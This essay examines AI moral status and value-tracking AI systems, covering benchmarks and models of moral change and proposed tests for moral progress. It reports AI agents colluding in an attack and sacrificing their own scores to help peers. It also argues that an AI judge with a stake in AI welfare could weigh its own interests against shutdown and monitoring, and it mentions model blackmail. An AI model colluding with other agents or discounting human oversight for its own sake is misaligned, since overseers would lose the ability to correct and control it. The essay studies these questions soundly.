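An AI system has an interest in concluding that AI systems deserve moral weight, but it can still be right. Interested parties have decided against their own side before, as when an all-male Australian parliament gave women the vote in 1902. People have the opposite interest, since they want to use AI systems without owing them anything, so a rule that disqualified every interested party would leave nobody to decide.

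But an AI judge creates difficulties that a human parliament does not. Copies of one model share the same biases, so a vote among a thousand of them is little better than asking one. Using a model from another company would still leave an AI system as the judge. Long, Sebo and Toni Sims have also pointed out that confining, monitoring, modifying and shutting down AI systems might harm them if they have interests, although these are the main ways people control them. A judge that gives AI systems moral weight therefore has a reason to count these possible harms against human oversight.

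In a 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, AI agents helped one another with an attack, and some sacrificed their own scores on a task to test techniques for the others. The evaluation group METR attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether concern for the others' welfare motivated the agents, since they may have treated the group as a single self.

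Giving the final decision to people would help, but AI systems can also influence people's judgement. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased their moral concern for AI systems in general more than describing it as autonomous did. People usually leave AI systems outside the moral circle, but a model that tells enough users it has feelings might change that, whether or not the claim is true.

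### Whether AI systems have interests

In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long propose that people owe at least some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally, and suggest one in a thousand as a threshold. People take precautions against much smaller risks, such as a plane crash. Sebo and Long argue that some AI systems will probably pass that threshold by 2030, because several serious theories of consciousness require only features that developers are already building or trying to build.

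In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch argues that when there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, society should take precautions in proportion to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens should help choose them. But he also warns that language models have learned from so much human writing about feelings that their words are poor evidence that they have any.

A weight lower than 0.3 could produce the same result if there were enough copies. If the developer in the example gave each copy a weight of 0.001, to match a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering fully, 200 million copies would gain only 200,000 units. It would take 30 billion copies to offset the 30 million units that people lose. Sebo and Long don't commit to this arithmetic, and a supporter of precaution could more easily recommend cheap protections for AI systems that take nothing from people.

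Critics think that even raising the question does harm. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argue that robots cannot have rights because they are tools through which people act on one another. They think the debate distracts from biased software, surveillance and the badly paid workers who label data for AI systems. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argues that treating machines as persons dehumanises real people and lets owners avoid responsibility for what their machines do. She thinks developers should not build machines to which people would have moral obligations.

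Sebo and Long could answer that a question can be real even if debating it is a distraction, and that people once called concern for animals a distraction from human suffering. But in the example, people do lose moral weight as AI systems gain it, which is what Birhane and van Dijk fear. Bryson's point about responsibility also applies, because the company that trains the model chooses its weights and the number of copies.

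*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) reports Parisa Moosavi's argument that machine learning brings machines no closer to having a good of their own. Pasandi and Pasandi propose setting consciousness aside and asking what obligations arise from the relationships people form with AI systems. One of their examples is the users of the companion app Replika who grieved when the company changed the app's personality. The clearest victims in that case were people, so the approach may support Birhane and van Dijk's position more than it supports moral standing for AI systems.

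The evidence about feelings is also inconclusive. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three recent studies that looked for something in models that works like pleasure or displeasure, whether or not the model consciously feels it. In one, researchers at Anthropic recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it read stories about 171 emotions. The main difference between the patterns matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In another, researchers asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier, and the answers were fairly consistent. In the third, a small model learned to find rewards in a maze, and a pattern linked to success there also appeared when it answered questions correctly.

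Williams concludes that the patterns meet some basic conditions for pleasant or unpleasant states. They have a positive and a negative direction, vary in strength, and respond consistently to events. But a pattern that represented only a preference, a judgement about what is good, or the feelings of a character in a story could also meet these conditions. The Anthropic researchers found that Claude used largely the same patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters.

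A feeling should also motivate whoever has it to seek what is pleasant and avoid what isn't, but the studies barely tested this. In one experiment that came close, strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern made Claude less likely to commit blackmail. Even a state that passed every test of this kind might not be conscious. For now, a designer who gives AI systems a moral weight of either 0.3 or 0 is going well beyond the evidence.

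### Laws and company principles

Some legislators have already taken positions on the legal status of AI systems. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. All three laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, and Utah's excludes weather and astronomical objects too. In Ohio, a 2025 bill proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and ban marriage to them. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape liability, and in 2020 the parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

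For AI systems, as for elephants and companies, legal personhood is weak evidence of moral standing. Utah, for example, punishes cruelty to animals but denies that an animal can be a legal person.

Developers have been less definite. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls their moral status deeply uncertain and asks Claude to consider the interests of any nonhuman beings that matter morally. It also asks Claude to put support for human oversight ahead of its other values, which offers some protection if Claude's own stake in the question biases its judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, told models to treat their own consciousness as an open question, neither claiming nor denying it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that even seems conscious, because people would start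 campaigning for its rights.

A company that judges whether its own models have moral standing also has a stake in the answer. If they do, it might have to ask whether it may run, retrain and delete millions of them. But a model that seems to have an inner life may also attract more customers. The new version in the example would count as regress by total weight if the test's designer took the list of groups from Utah's statute, which would leave AI systems out, but as progress if the designer relied on Anthropic's constitution and included them, as it might allow.

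## AI systems that follow or forecast changing values

If people's values change for the worse, a value-tracking system will probably change with them, unless something like the expansion test stops it.

### Nine centuries of text

Developers mostly train their models on the preferences of people alive today. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this could cause value lock-in, in which AI systems repeat the moral errors of their time to so many people that the errors persist. They want systems to learn how values changed in the past, and ProgressGym is a collection of texts, models and benchmarks for attempting this.

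The texts run from 1221 to 2022 and include books, newspapers and legal documents, nearly all in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, the researchers further trained a small and a large version of Meta's language model Llama 3 on that century's writing. The eighteen models stand in for the people of their centuries. The researchers asked each model a set of 5,104 questions and converted its answers into nineteen numbers, which measure, for example, how firmly the answers oppose deception and how traditional a view of the world they express.

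An AI system then moves through the centuries in order and attempts one of three tasks. The first, called following, is to match the values of the century it has reached. The second, predicting, is to match the values of later centuries as well. In the third, co-evolving, the system also influences people. At each step, the researchers train the human stand-in on the next century's answers and then on the AI system's answers, and check the stand-in's resulting values.

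### Whether a later century is the right answer

All three tasks measure how similar two sets of nineteen numbers are, on a scale where 1 means that they have the same proportions. In the task of following changing values, the similarities add up to at most 8. The correct answer for each century is the values people held at the time, so a system gets the highest score for the seventeenth century by matching that century's values, including its prejudices.

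The other two tasks favour later centuries. Let sₖ be the similarity between the values under test and those of century k. The score for one step is

Σₘ max(sₘ, sₘ₊₁, …, s₉), with m running from 1 to 9.

With only three centuries, a system with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9. A system with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would score 0.9 three times, or 2.7, because its best match is with the last century. Similarity to any century can therefore raise the score, but similarity to the latest one counts the most.

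Qiu and colleagues call this score a measure of progress and also describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral". The formula is neutral between equality and hierarchy, but it treats later values as better. If someone ran the prediction task on German texts year by year from 1925 to 1940, a system that turned against Jews early would earn points for anticipating the change.

Century-long steps hide a short regression like the Nazi years, because a single model covers both those years and the decades after them. This protects the system against short regressions but not long ones. The Atlantic slave trade grew from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, so a system in the sixteenth century could earn points by predicting the values of later slave traders.

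The researchers tried two kinds of system. The first adopts each century's values as they arrive. The second extends past trends and adopts the values it predicts. It records people's preference between two answers as +1 or −1. If people preferred an answer that protected a minority in one century and a hostile answer in the next, a straight line through +1 and −1 continues to −3, so the system trains on the hostile answer three times. It would therefore regress morally further than people had.

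Systems that made straight-line forecasts of changing values usually did worse than systems that only followed them, and a system that made no predictions got the best score in the predicting task, 31.7 out of 45. A more elaborate forecaster led slightly in the co-evolving task, 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results exploratory.

The researchers also acknowledge that their models reflect the values of past centuries only to a limited extent. The models for all nine centuries looked much alike on basic moral concerns such as care and fairness. Morality may have been that stable, but the similarity could also arise because all the models began as the same modern one. When the researchers asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, its answer described what people believe "in many monarchies", as an encyclopedia would.

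The nineteen numbers are also a poor input for the expansion test. A high score for care shows that a model treats cruelty as wrong, but not whose suffering it takes into account. A designer would have to ask the models about particular groups, as researchers have done to measure how much moral weight today's models give each group.

### Models that have read only old books

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to answer as if it lived in 1930 does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old texts alone. One of the largest, Talkie, was trained only on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others trained on text with cutoffs between 1875 and 1913. It also reports that Talkie needs 41 per cent more data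 to encode text from after 1930 than the same length of text from before, as expected if later writing is unfamiliar to it.

These models can reproduce the prejudices of the era whose writing they follow. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented statistics about foreign Jews. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. This is only one sample of each kind, and the hostile passages came from a prompt that named the subject, but they suggest that the prejudice is easy to bring out. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise warns that its model of Classical Chinese repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social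 rank.

Even a perfect model of old texts would not represent everyone who lived then. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model may smooth over the differences between documents. People whom a society excluded often had less chance to write and publish, so the views missing from the records are likely to be the ones most needed for the expansion test.

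Talking to such a model can also change how people judge moral progress. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people try to predict the moral opinions of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Afterwards, those who had worked with Talkie were less inclined towards the common belief that people used to be more moral. Their judgments may have become more accurate, but if an AI system asked them whether values had improved, their answers would partly reflect the influence of another AI system.

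AI systems that learn from people's opinions and also influence them could entrench mistakes on a large scale. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 people estimating the same quantity. The system gives people's opinions a trust level of λ₁, and people give its opinion a trust level of λ₂. They don't realise that its opinion already includes their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes confident of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens when both trust levels are slightly above 0.1.

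The evidence from real use is weaker. In records of conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions, but in some cases it rose over time. The formal model also assumes that there is a correct answer, and not everyone accepts that moral questions have one. Double counting would mislead a value-tracking system whether or not they do, because the system could report that the public had adopted a view that the system itself had been spreading.

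### Forecasting American survey answers

Researchers can check a forecast much sooner if it looks only a few years ahead. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tests language models on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral and political questions since 1972. He gives a model the past results for one question, tells it what year it is, and asks it to forecast a single number. In the cleanest trial, he uses GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to predict answers collected in 2024.

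The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, with a likely range of 66 to 72, but the actual figure was 55 per cent. Acceptance had fallen among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and by ten points among people under thirty. Over the same three years, support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 56 to 60 per cent, so a general forecast that Americans were becoming more liberal, or less liberal, would have been wrong about one of the two issues.

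Ghenis doubts that all of the fall was real. The survey used face-to-face interviews until 2020, a mixture of methods in 2021, and mainly web forms after that. People may admit opinions on a web form that they would hide from an interviewer. But by his figures, 61 per cent gave the accepting answer in 2022, when the survey was already mainly online, so the change of method does not easily explain the drop between 2022 and 2024.

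He also mentions that 2024 was a polarised election year, and at one point he treats the fall as noise in a 48-year rise. He suggests that AI developers should aim at the long trend. A system that followed long trends would have been right to ignore the sudden changes in Germany in 1933, but in 1790 it would also have ignored the campaign against slavery, because slavery was thousands of years old. The preference for long trends is a rule about time, like ProgressGym's preference for later centuries, and neither rule distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

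According to the study's introduction, language models forecast 2.2 times as accurately as standard methods such as extending a trend line. The trial in its results chapter shows a smaller advantage. An older model, GPT-3.5, predicted the 2024 answers to sixteen questions from figures up to 2010. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for simply repeating the 2010 figures, which makes it 1.44 times as accurate. Even this may overstate its forecasting ability, because its training data ran to September 2021 and could have included surveys from most of the forecast period.

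Most of the questions are about acts and policies, so the answers show only indirectly who counts. Someone can think same-sex relations are wrong and still want gay people to have the same protection as everyone else, and someone who doesn't object to the relations may still despise gay people. If a machine used the share of people who accept same-sex relations as the weight of gay people, that weight would fall from 0.62 to 0.55, which would count as regress under the no-loser version. If the machine also counted the answers on abortion as a gain for women, the overall change would be mixed and get no verdict.

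### A moving target without a moral direction

The Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study what happens when people's own AI assistants learn their values and influence them in return. In their model, V is a list of numbers for a person's values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the person best in the society of the time. The assistant updates its picture by the rule

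M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

where λ is how fast it learns. The person's values change by

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + chance.

The number α is the strength of the assistant's pull on people, and w is how quickly they learn from the society around them. Because M always lags behind V, the assistant pulls people towards what they used to think.

If E moves at a steady speed, and ignoring social influence and chance, a person's values trail behind it by (1 + α/λ)/w steps. With the researchers' standard settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of person and assistant always grows as the assistant's influence, α, increases. In their simulations of a sudden change in society, people with strongly influential assistants took longer to recover.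 These people also kept using their assistants, because each assistant still agreed with its user even when both were out of date.

This is their version of lock-in, and with a steady E it amounts to a delay. The effects are stronger when society's norms depend in turn on what people think, because the assistants then slow down the whole society.

The lag counts as a loss in the model because E stands for the values that bring the most benefit. In Germany after 1933, an official who adopted the regime's values had better prospects than one who did not, so E moved towards those values. An assistant that doubled the lag would have delayed its users' adoption of Nazism as much as it would have delayed other users' acceptance of the abolition of slavery. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish adaptive from harmful change, and that a strong tie to earlier values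 might sometimes protect people, for example when human rights are being eroded.

Their proposed remedy makes the problem worse. They lower α when a person's values are far from E, so the assistant restrains the person less after a sudden change and more once the person has caught up. In 1933 it would have relaxed its restraint just when its users most needed it. For the assistant to resist that change and still accept abolition, someone would have to give it a standard that E lacks.

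### A change of values or a change of answer

A system that follows values must also detect when they have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many violent crimes they had committed. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had sixty choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session.

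On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. The researchers also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. One type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted most than for the 147 who were steady in both.

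Some of these shifts may have been real changes of mind. The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case it probably should not. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from people's choices alone and need to ask for their reasons.

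The kidney choices are a closer measure of moral weight than the survey questions. Someone who stops holding heavy drinking against a patient gives drinkers more weight. But when two patients need the same kidney, raising one's chances lowers the other's. If a machine treated those chances as weights, the no-loser version of the test could never determine whether such a change was progress.

Random changes of mind would mostly cancel out in a survey of thousands, so they do not explain the seven-point fall in acceptance of same-sex relations. They matter more for a personal assistant, which learns from only one person. They also matter for the no-loser version, which reacts to any loss. If nobody's values have changed, and measurement errors are equally likely to raise or lower each of ten groups, the chance that no group appears to lose is 1 in 1,024.

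If a designer set the machine to ignore losses of less than, say, two percentage points, a group could lose one point in every survey, and thirty points over thirty surveys, without the machine registering a loss.

### A filter that accepts only expansions

Suppose a value-tracking system adopts only changes that pass the expansion test. Under the no-loser version of the test, the system would have rejected the German civil service law of April 1933, at least if it considered that law separately. It would also reject the recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations if it treated survey answers about such relations as a measure of moral weight.

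The filter can also keep the system's values decades out of date. Australia's Franchise Act of 1902 was a mixed change, so the system would have kept the values of 1901 and continued to deny most white women the vote. It could have accepted their vote only once no group was worse off than in 1901. That would not have happened before 1949, when Aboriginal people who could vote in their own state regained the federal vote.

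The system would not have to wait if it accepted changes group by group, adopting every increase in a group's weight and rejecting every decrease. Each group would then keep the highest weight the system had ever recorded for it, even if that weight was high only because of survey error. For example, if a group's real weight stays at 0.5 and survey errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of twenty survey results will average about 0.59, even though nobody's values have changed.

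A mistaken inclusion is harder to correct, because removing a group's moral standing, with nothing else changed, fails all three versions of the test. The filter therefore keeps any being it should not have let in. If each accepted change independently has a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake, the chance of no mistakes after n changes is 0.9ⁿ.

| Accepted changes | Chance of no mistake | Average number of mistakes |
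|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 20 | 12% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 |

The system would need an error rate of about 1 in 190 or lower to have a 90 per cent chance of making no mistakes in twenty changes. If it instead reviewed its values after each change and undid half of its mistakes, the average number remaining after a review would level off at 0.1. But a review that can remove beings from the moral circle can also remove the wrong ones, which the filter was supposed to prevent.

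Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A designer with a bad theory of interests might admit companies to the moral circle, then nations, then brands, all for the same reason. If one designer in ten made only mistakes and the other nine made none, the chance of having no mistakes after twenty changes would be 90 per cent, instead of 12 per cent with independent mistakes. The average number of mistakes would still be two, but they would all be in the systems built by that one designer in ten.

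This matters more when a mistaken inclusion would do more harm. Giving the Whanganui River permanent standing would probably do little harm, even if Sauer is right about rivers, but giving permanent weight to every running copy of an AI model could do a great deal.

The filter also makes the order of events matter. Suppose that Ireland's 1983 amendment and its 2018 repeal changed the weights of women and fetuses by equal and opposite amounts, as in the invented figures used earlier. A total-weight filter with fetuses on its list would have let the amendment change the system's values and blocked the repeal from changing them back. With fetuses off the list, it would have blocked the amendment, leaving nothing for the repeal to reverse.

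People could get around the filter under the counting version, which lets gains for some groups hide the removal of another, as in the German case. Someone who wanted to correct a mistake could attach the correction to an unrelated expansion, but someone who wanted to get rid of a minority could use the same method.

The filter would also influence the system's users. In the DeepMind model, an assistant that refuses a change keeps its values, M, fixed. If society's values, E, then stay constant, and social influence and chance are again ignored, a person's values settle at (αM + wE)/(α + w). With the standard settings, that is two-thirds of the way from society's values to the assistant's. If a society lowers the moral weight it gives a minority from 0.9 to 0.2 and the assistant stays at 0.9, its users end up at about 0.67. But if a society wrongly gives AI systems a weight of 0.3 and later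 returns to 0, an assistant that accepted the first change and refused the second keeps its users at 0.2.

These figures rest on the assumption that people keep listening to an assistant that disagrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to use an assistant less as it represents their values less accurately, but their equation for V does not reduce the assistant's influence when use falls. The people who had turned most strongly against the minority would probably be the first to stop using it.

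## Proposed repairs to the test

A filter that accepts only expansions can approve a change that ruins a small group if the gains elsewhere are large, and it can't undo a mistaken inclusion. Designers could repair the test in several ways, but most of the repairs require them to judge what different beings are owed, which they had hoped to avoid.

### A floor under every group

The simplest repair is to add a floor, so that no change passes the test if it takes life, liberty or legal personhood from any group, however much other groups gain. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states, sets a similar floor. It lists a few rights that no state may suspend even in an emergency, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and recognition as a person before the law.

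With a floor of basic protections, adding any number of farm animals to the moral circle cannot make up for the murder of a minority. The floor still allows the changes that took power from barons and slaveholders, because they kept their lives, their freedom and their legal personhood. It would also block a move to Singer's view of killing, if it protects newborns.

Measurement error causes fewer false alarms with a floor than with the no-loser version. Suppose ten groups each have a real weight of 0.5, the floor is at 0.3, and survey errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If no weight changes between two surveys, at least one group will almost certainly appear to lose, but the chance that any group appears to fall below the floor is about 1 in 3,000. The floor also stops a slow decline that the no-loser version might miss if its designer set it to ignore small losses, because the machine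 compares each group's weight with a fixed level rather than with the previous survey.

The drawback is that a machine with a low floor reacts late. The civil service law of April 1933 took jobs from Jewish Germans, and the Nuremberg Laws took political rights and the freedom to marry whom they chose, but neither directly took life, physical liberty or legal personhood. The machine would have reacted by November 1938, when the police sent about 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. It might have reacted earlier, to the emergency decree of February 1933, which suspended protection against arbitrary arrest. But that decree applied to all Germans and the government presented it as a defence against communists, so the machine would have had no reason to examine the treatment of Jews. The Australian Act of 1902 would not breach this floor, because voting isn't on the list.

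Adding more rights to the floor requires more exceptions. A floor that includes the freedom to marry, for example, rules out raising the minimum age for marriage. Even physical liberty needs exceptions, and the 1966 treaty leaves it off the list of rights that states may never suspend. Buchanan and Powell count it as progress that people now condemn forcing sex on a spouse. English courts ruled only in 1991 that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife, and husbands have gone to prison since. A machine that listed those men as a group would record the ruling as a loss of liberty for them.

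The designer also has to decide whether the floor applies only to the new values or also to how people brought them about. About 700,000 soldiers died in the American Civil War, whereas Britain abolished slavery in its empire without a war. Buchanan and Powell think a change can still be progress when bringing it about involves serious moral harm, though less harm is better. A floor that also applied to how the change happened would reject American abolition because of the war.

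A machine can apply the floor without further moral judgement once it has lists of the protections, the exceptions and the beings covered. Governments have largely agreed on the protections, at least on paper, but not on which beings they cover. If fetuses are on the list, the floor blocks Ireland's repeal of the Eighth Amendment. If AI systems are on it, switching one off might count as taking a life.

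### Asking for the reasons

Buchanan and Powell count an expansion as better moral reasoning when it removes an arbitrary limit on a moral rule or an inconsistency in how people apply it. For example, people who already condemned inflicting pointless pain had no good reason to make an exception for animals.

Buchanan and Powell cite *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), in which the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people reason when they notice that they react differently to two cases that seem alike. They have to find a difference that matters morally or change one of their reactions. The repaired test would accept an expansion only if it resolved such an inconsistency.

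This repair handles some of the earlier cases well. It distinguishes between the two halves of the Australian Act, because admitting women removed an arbitrary limit and barring Aboriginal people imposed one. It also gives a reason not to include companies, since a company's lack of feelings is a relevant difference between it and its owners.

Language models could do part of the work, since they can quickly find counterexamples to moral arguments. In *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (Blog of the APA, 2021), Charlie Blunden uses two counterexamples to rebut the argument that being gay is wrong because it is unnatural. Homosexual behaviour is common in other species, so it is not unnatural in the ordinary sense. Dental anaesthesia is unnatural and nobody objects to it, so being unnatural does not make something wrong.

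But people can apply an openly racial principle consistently, as Senator Matheson did in Australia. According to Buchanan and Powell, a manual in Nazi Germany told schoolteachers to teach children the Golden Rule but added that it applied only to racial comrades. A machine checking the manual for contradictions would not find one in that rule.

Consistency also doesn't determine which of the two reactions should change. When courts ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to stop segregating its public facilities, the city closed its swimming pools to everyone, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed it. Black and white residents then had equal access only because neither could use the pools. Similarly, one can remove the inconsistency Singer describes in how people treat animals and disabled people by protecting chimpanzees more or newborns less.

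The designer must also decide whether the test should judge the reasons lawmakers had or reasons someone could have given them. If actual reasons matter, the machine must again guess whether Göring was sincere, and it would reject Caracalla's grant of citizenship if he only wanted more tax revenue. If any good reason is enough, the German ban on tearing the legs off living frogs passes easily, as it should, but we learn nothing about the government that enacted it.

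A machine can find inconsistencies without taking sides, but it can't resolve many of them. The parents in the Alabama embryo case appealed to consistency when they asked why an embryo's location should matter. Their opponents could agree that location doesn't matter and answer that having a mind does.

### Hearing the people affected

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson concludes from the history of abolition that people are poor judges of reasons that threaten their own position. She argues that moral argument alone often failed to persuade people who benefited from slavery, because they could always find a counterargument. Enslaved and free Black people had more effect when they pressed their claims through petitions, escapes and revolts that white people found hard to ignore.

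Buchanan and Powell take up her point that inequality distorts moral judgement. For example, they cite a letter that Alexis de Tocqueville quotes from an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France. She writes to her daughter as a loving grandmother, then approves of the torture and hanging of people from a nearby village who had protested against taxes. Discrimination can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If a society keeps women out of schools, its members will meet few educated women and may conclude that women can't reason.

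Under a procedural repair, a change would pass only if the people it affects had a real hearing. Australia's Act fails, since Aboriginal people had no seat in the parliament that excluded them. The Whanganui settlement does better because the government negotiated it with the iwi, although Reynecke's criticism suggests that the government excluded ownership, the most important question, from the negotiations.

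A hearing may achieve little. In Belgium, Flemish officials consulted Jewish and Muslim representatives before the ban on slaughter without stunning, and the courts heard their objections afterwards, but they lost each time. If the test requires only a hearing, a majority can pass it by listening politely and then doing what it had already planned.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a more demanding standard, based on an ideal conversation that includes everyone affected. The participants rely on the best available information, try to understand one another, and look for an outcome they can all live with. Real discussions never meet this standard, but people can ask how far a discussion fell short and what would have happened if it had not.

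A slaveholder might say that he could not live with abolition. Kitcher can answer that someone who refuses to give enslaved people's interests any weight isn't taking part in the way the conversation requires. That seems right to me, but it means the procedure starts from the principle that everyone affected counts, so it can't be a neutral way of discovering who counts.

Animals, fetuses and future people can't take part, so somebody has to speak for them. The Whanganui River has two representatives, and Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. In 2014 Alabama let judges appoint a guardian for the fetus when a girl under eighteen sought a court's permission for an abortion without her parents' consent. Appointing a guardian already treated the fetus as a party with interests. A federal judge struck the provision down in 2017. AI systems present the opposite difficulty,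 because they can argue fluently for themselves whether or not they have interests.

A designer might ask a language model to play the missing participants. Judging by models trained on old texts, this would probably work worst for excluded groups, who most need it, because they left fewer writings for a model to learn from.

Blunden describes a version that a machine could run more easily, based on an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Smyth. This version checks whether people formed their moral views in conditions that usually help people get things right, such as material security, education and contact with others. In a 2020 survey that Blunden cites, 94 per cent of Swedes but only 7 per cent of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality. By Smyth's argument, Sweden's conditions are a reason to trust the Swedish answer. A machine can measure schooling and income without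 judging anyone's values. But the designer must first accept that the conditions that help people get science right also help them get morals right, and Blunden admits that a critic could deny this. Germany is a difficult case because it had some of the best universities in the world when the Nazis came to power in 1933. Smyth's supporters could reply that the Depression had destroyed its material security.

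### Watching for threats and dehumanising language

That reply fits Buchanan and Powell's own account of how moral progress reverses. They compare human morality to the water flea. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people likewise become hostile to outsiders when they detect signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as disease, raids or competition for food. Safer conditions allow people to be more generous, so Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good.

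Their evidence comes from several fields. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that people in places with more infectious disease tend to be more ethnocentric. Other psychologists found that reminders of disease, scarcity or physical danger provoke fear, anger and disgust towards other groups. In experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, one player offered a stranger part of a sum of money, and both got nothing if the stranger refused. People from societies with developed markets made fairer offers than people from societies without them.

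This evidence better supports the general idea that exclusion depends on circumstances than the specific idea that it depends on threat. Countries with a lot of disease also tend to be poor, so the effects of disease and poverty are hard to separate. Henrich's players faced no threat from anyone, so their offers mainly show that institutions affect how people treat strangers.

For a value-tracking system, the most useful part of the theory is that falsely believing in a threat has the same effect as facing a real one. Politicians can therefore produce that effect just by talking about a threat. Buchanan and Powell point to Nazi propaganda that depicted Jews as rats and bacilli, and to broadcasts and articles in Rwanda that called Tutsis cockroaches before and during the genocide. Such language arouses disgust and weakens the inhibition against harming other people. American eugenicists used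 it about members of their own society, comparing people with supposedly defective genes to vermin and to sewage in the water supply, and calculating how much those people's descendants would cost the public.

A machine could count such comparisons in newspapers and speeches. It could also look for articles that blame a whole group for one member's crime, since people tend to generalise from an outsider's violence but not their kindness. Neither method requires a theory of who has moral standing, and together they would have given plenty of warning in Germany.

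It would have been less useful in Australia and New York, where many supporters of exclusion described the people they excluded as incapable rather than dangerous. Euphemisms such as "cleansing" would also be harder to detect than insults. Sauer observes in *Moral Teleology* that disputes about fetuses, companies and patients who have permanently lost consciousness don't seem to depend on fear of outsiders at all.

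Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues more broadly that if inclusion needs safety and prosperity, it will be out of reach in the poor and violent places that need it most. Buchanan and Powell wanted to refute conservatives who think that evolution limits how far the circle can grow, but Sauer thinks they have conceded the point for those places. He would rely less on making people feel concern for outsiders, and more on weakening the disgust that supports discrimination and on institutions that make people cooperate whatever they feel.

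If Sauer is right, the system should monitor courts and constitutions as well as public mood. A wave of hateful speech might do less harm in a country with strong courts than in one with weak courts. In a country that has been at war for twenty years, a system that monitored only for harsh conditions would give the same warning every day.

The moral circle can also expand under harsh conditions. German women won the vote in November 1918, during military defeat, hunger, revolution and an influenza pandemic. Distrusting every change made under threat would have meant distrusting that one too, so signs of threat can justify a closer look at a change but can't establish whether it is progress.

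### Several measures at once

Another way to avoid relying on the moral circle alone is to measure something else alongside it. *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* (Evans, 2017) proposes the average welfare of a population. Evans treats welfare as evidence of moral progress, not as the same thing. He compares it to the brain activity that accompanies pain, which doctors can use as evidence of pain even if philosophers disagree about what pain is.

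Evans argues that people from most moral traditions can accept this proxy, because happier people tend to be more generous and helpful, and happier countries tend to have less corruption and fewer human rights violations. He would use both surveys of how satisfied people are and objective information such as health and access to education. One index he recommends has nine components, including resilience, supportive relationships and trust.

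Evans also lists ways the proxy can fail. Average welfare rises if a disease kills the frail or a government kills the unhappy. It might also rise because of a drug, or because a majority exploits a minority. He thinks the exploitation case is unlikely in practice, since extra wealth adds little to the happiness of people who are already well off, and countries with high welfare tend to have fewer exploitative institutions.

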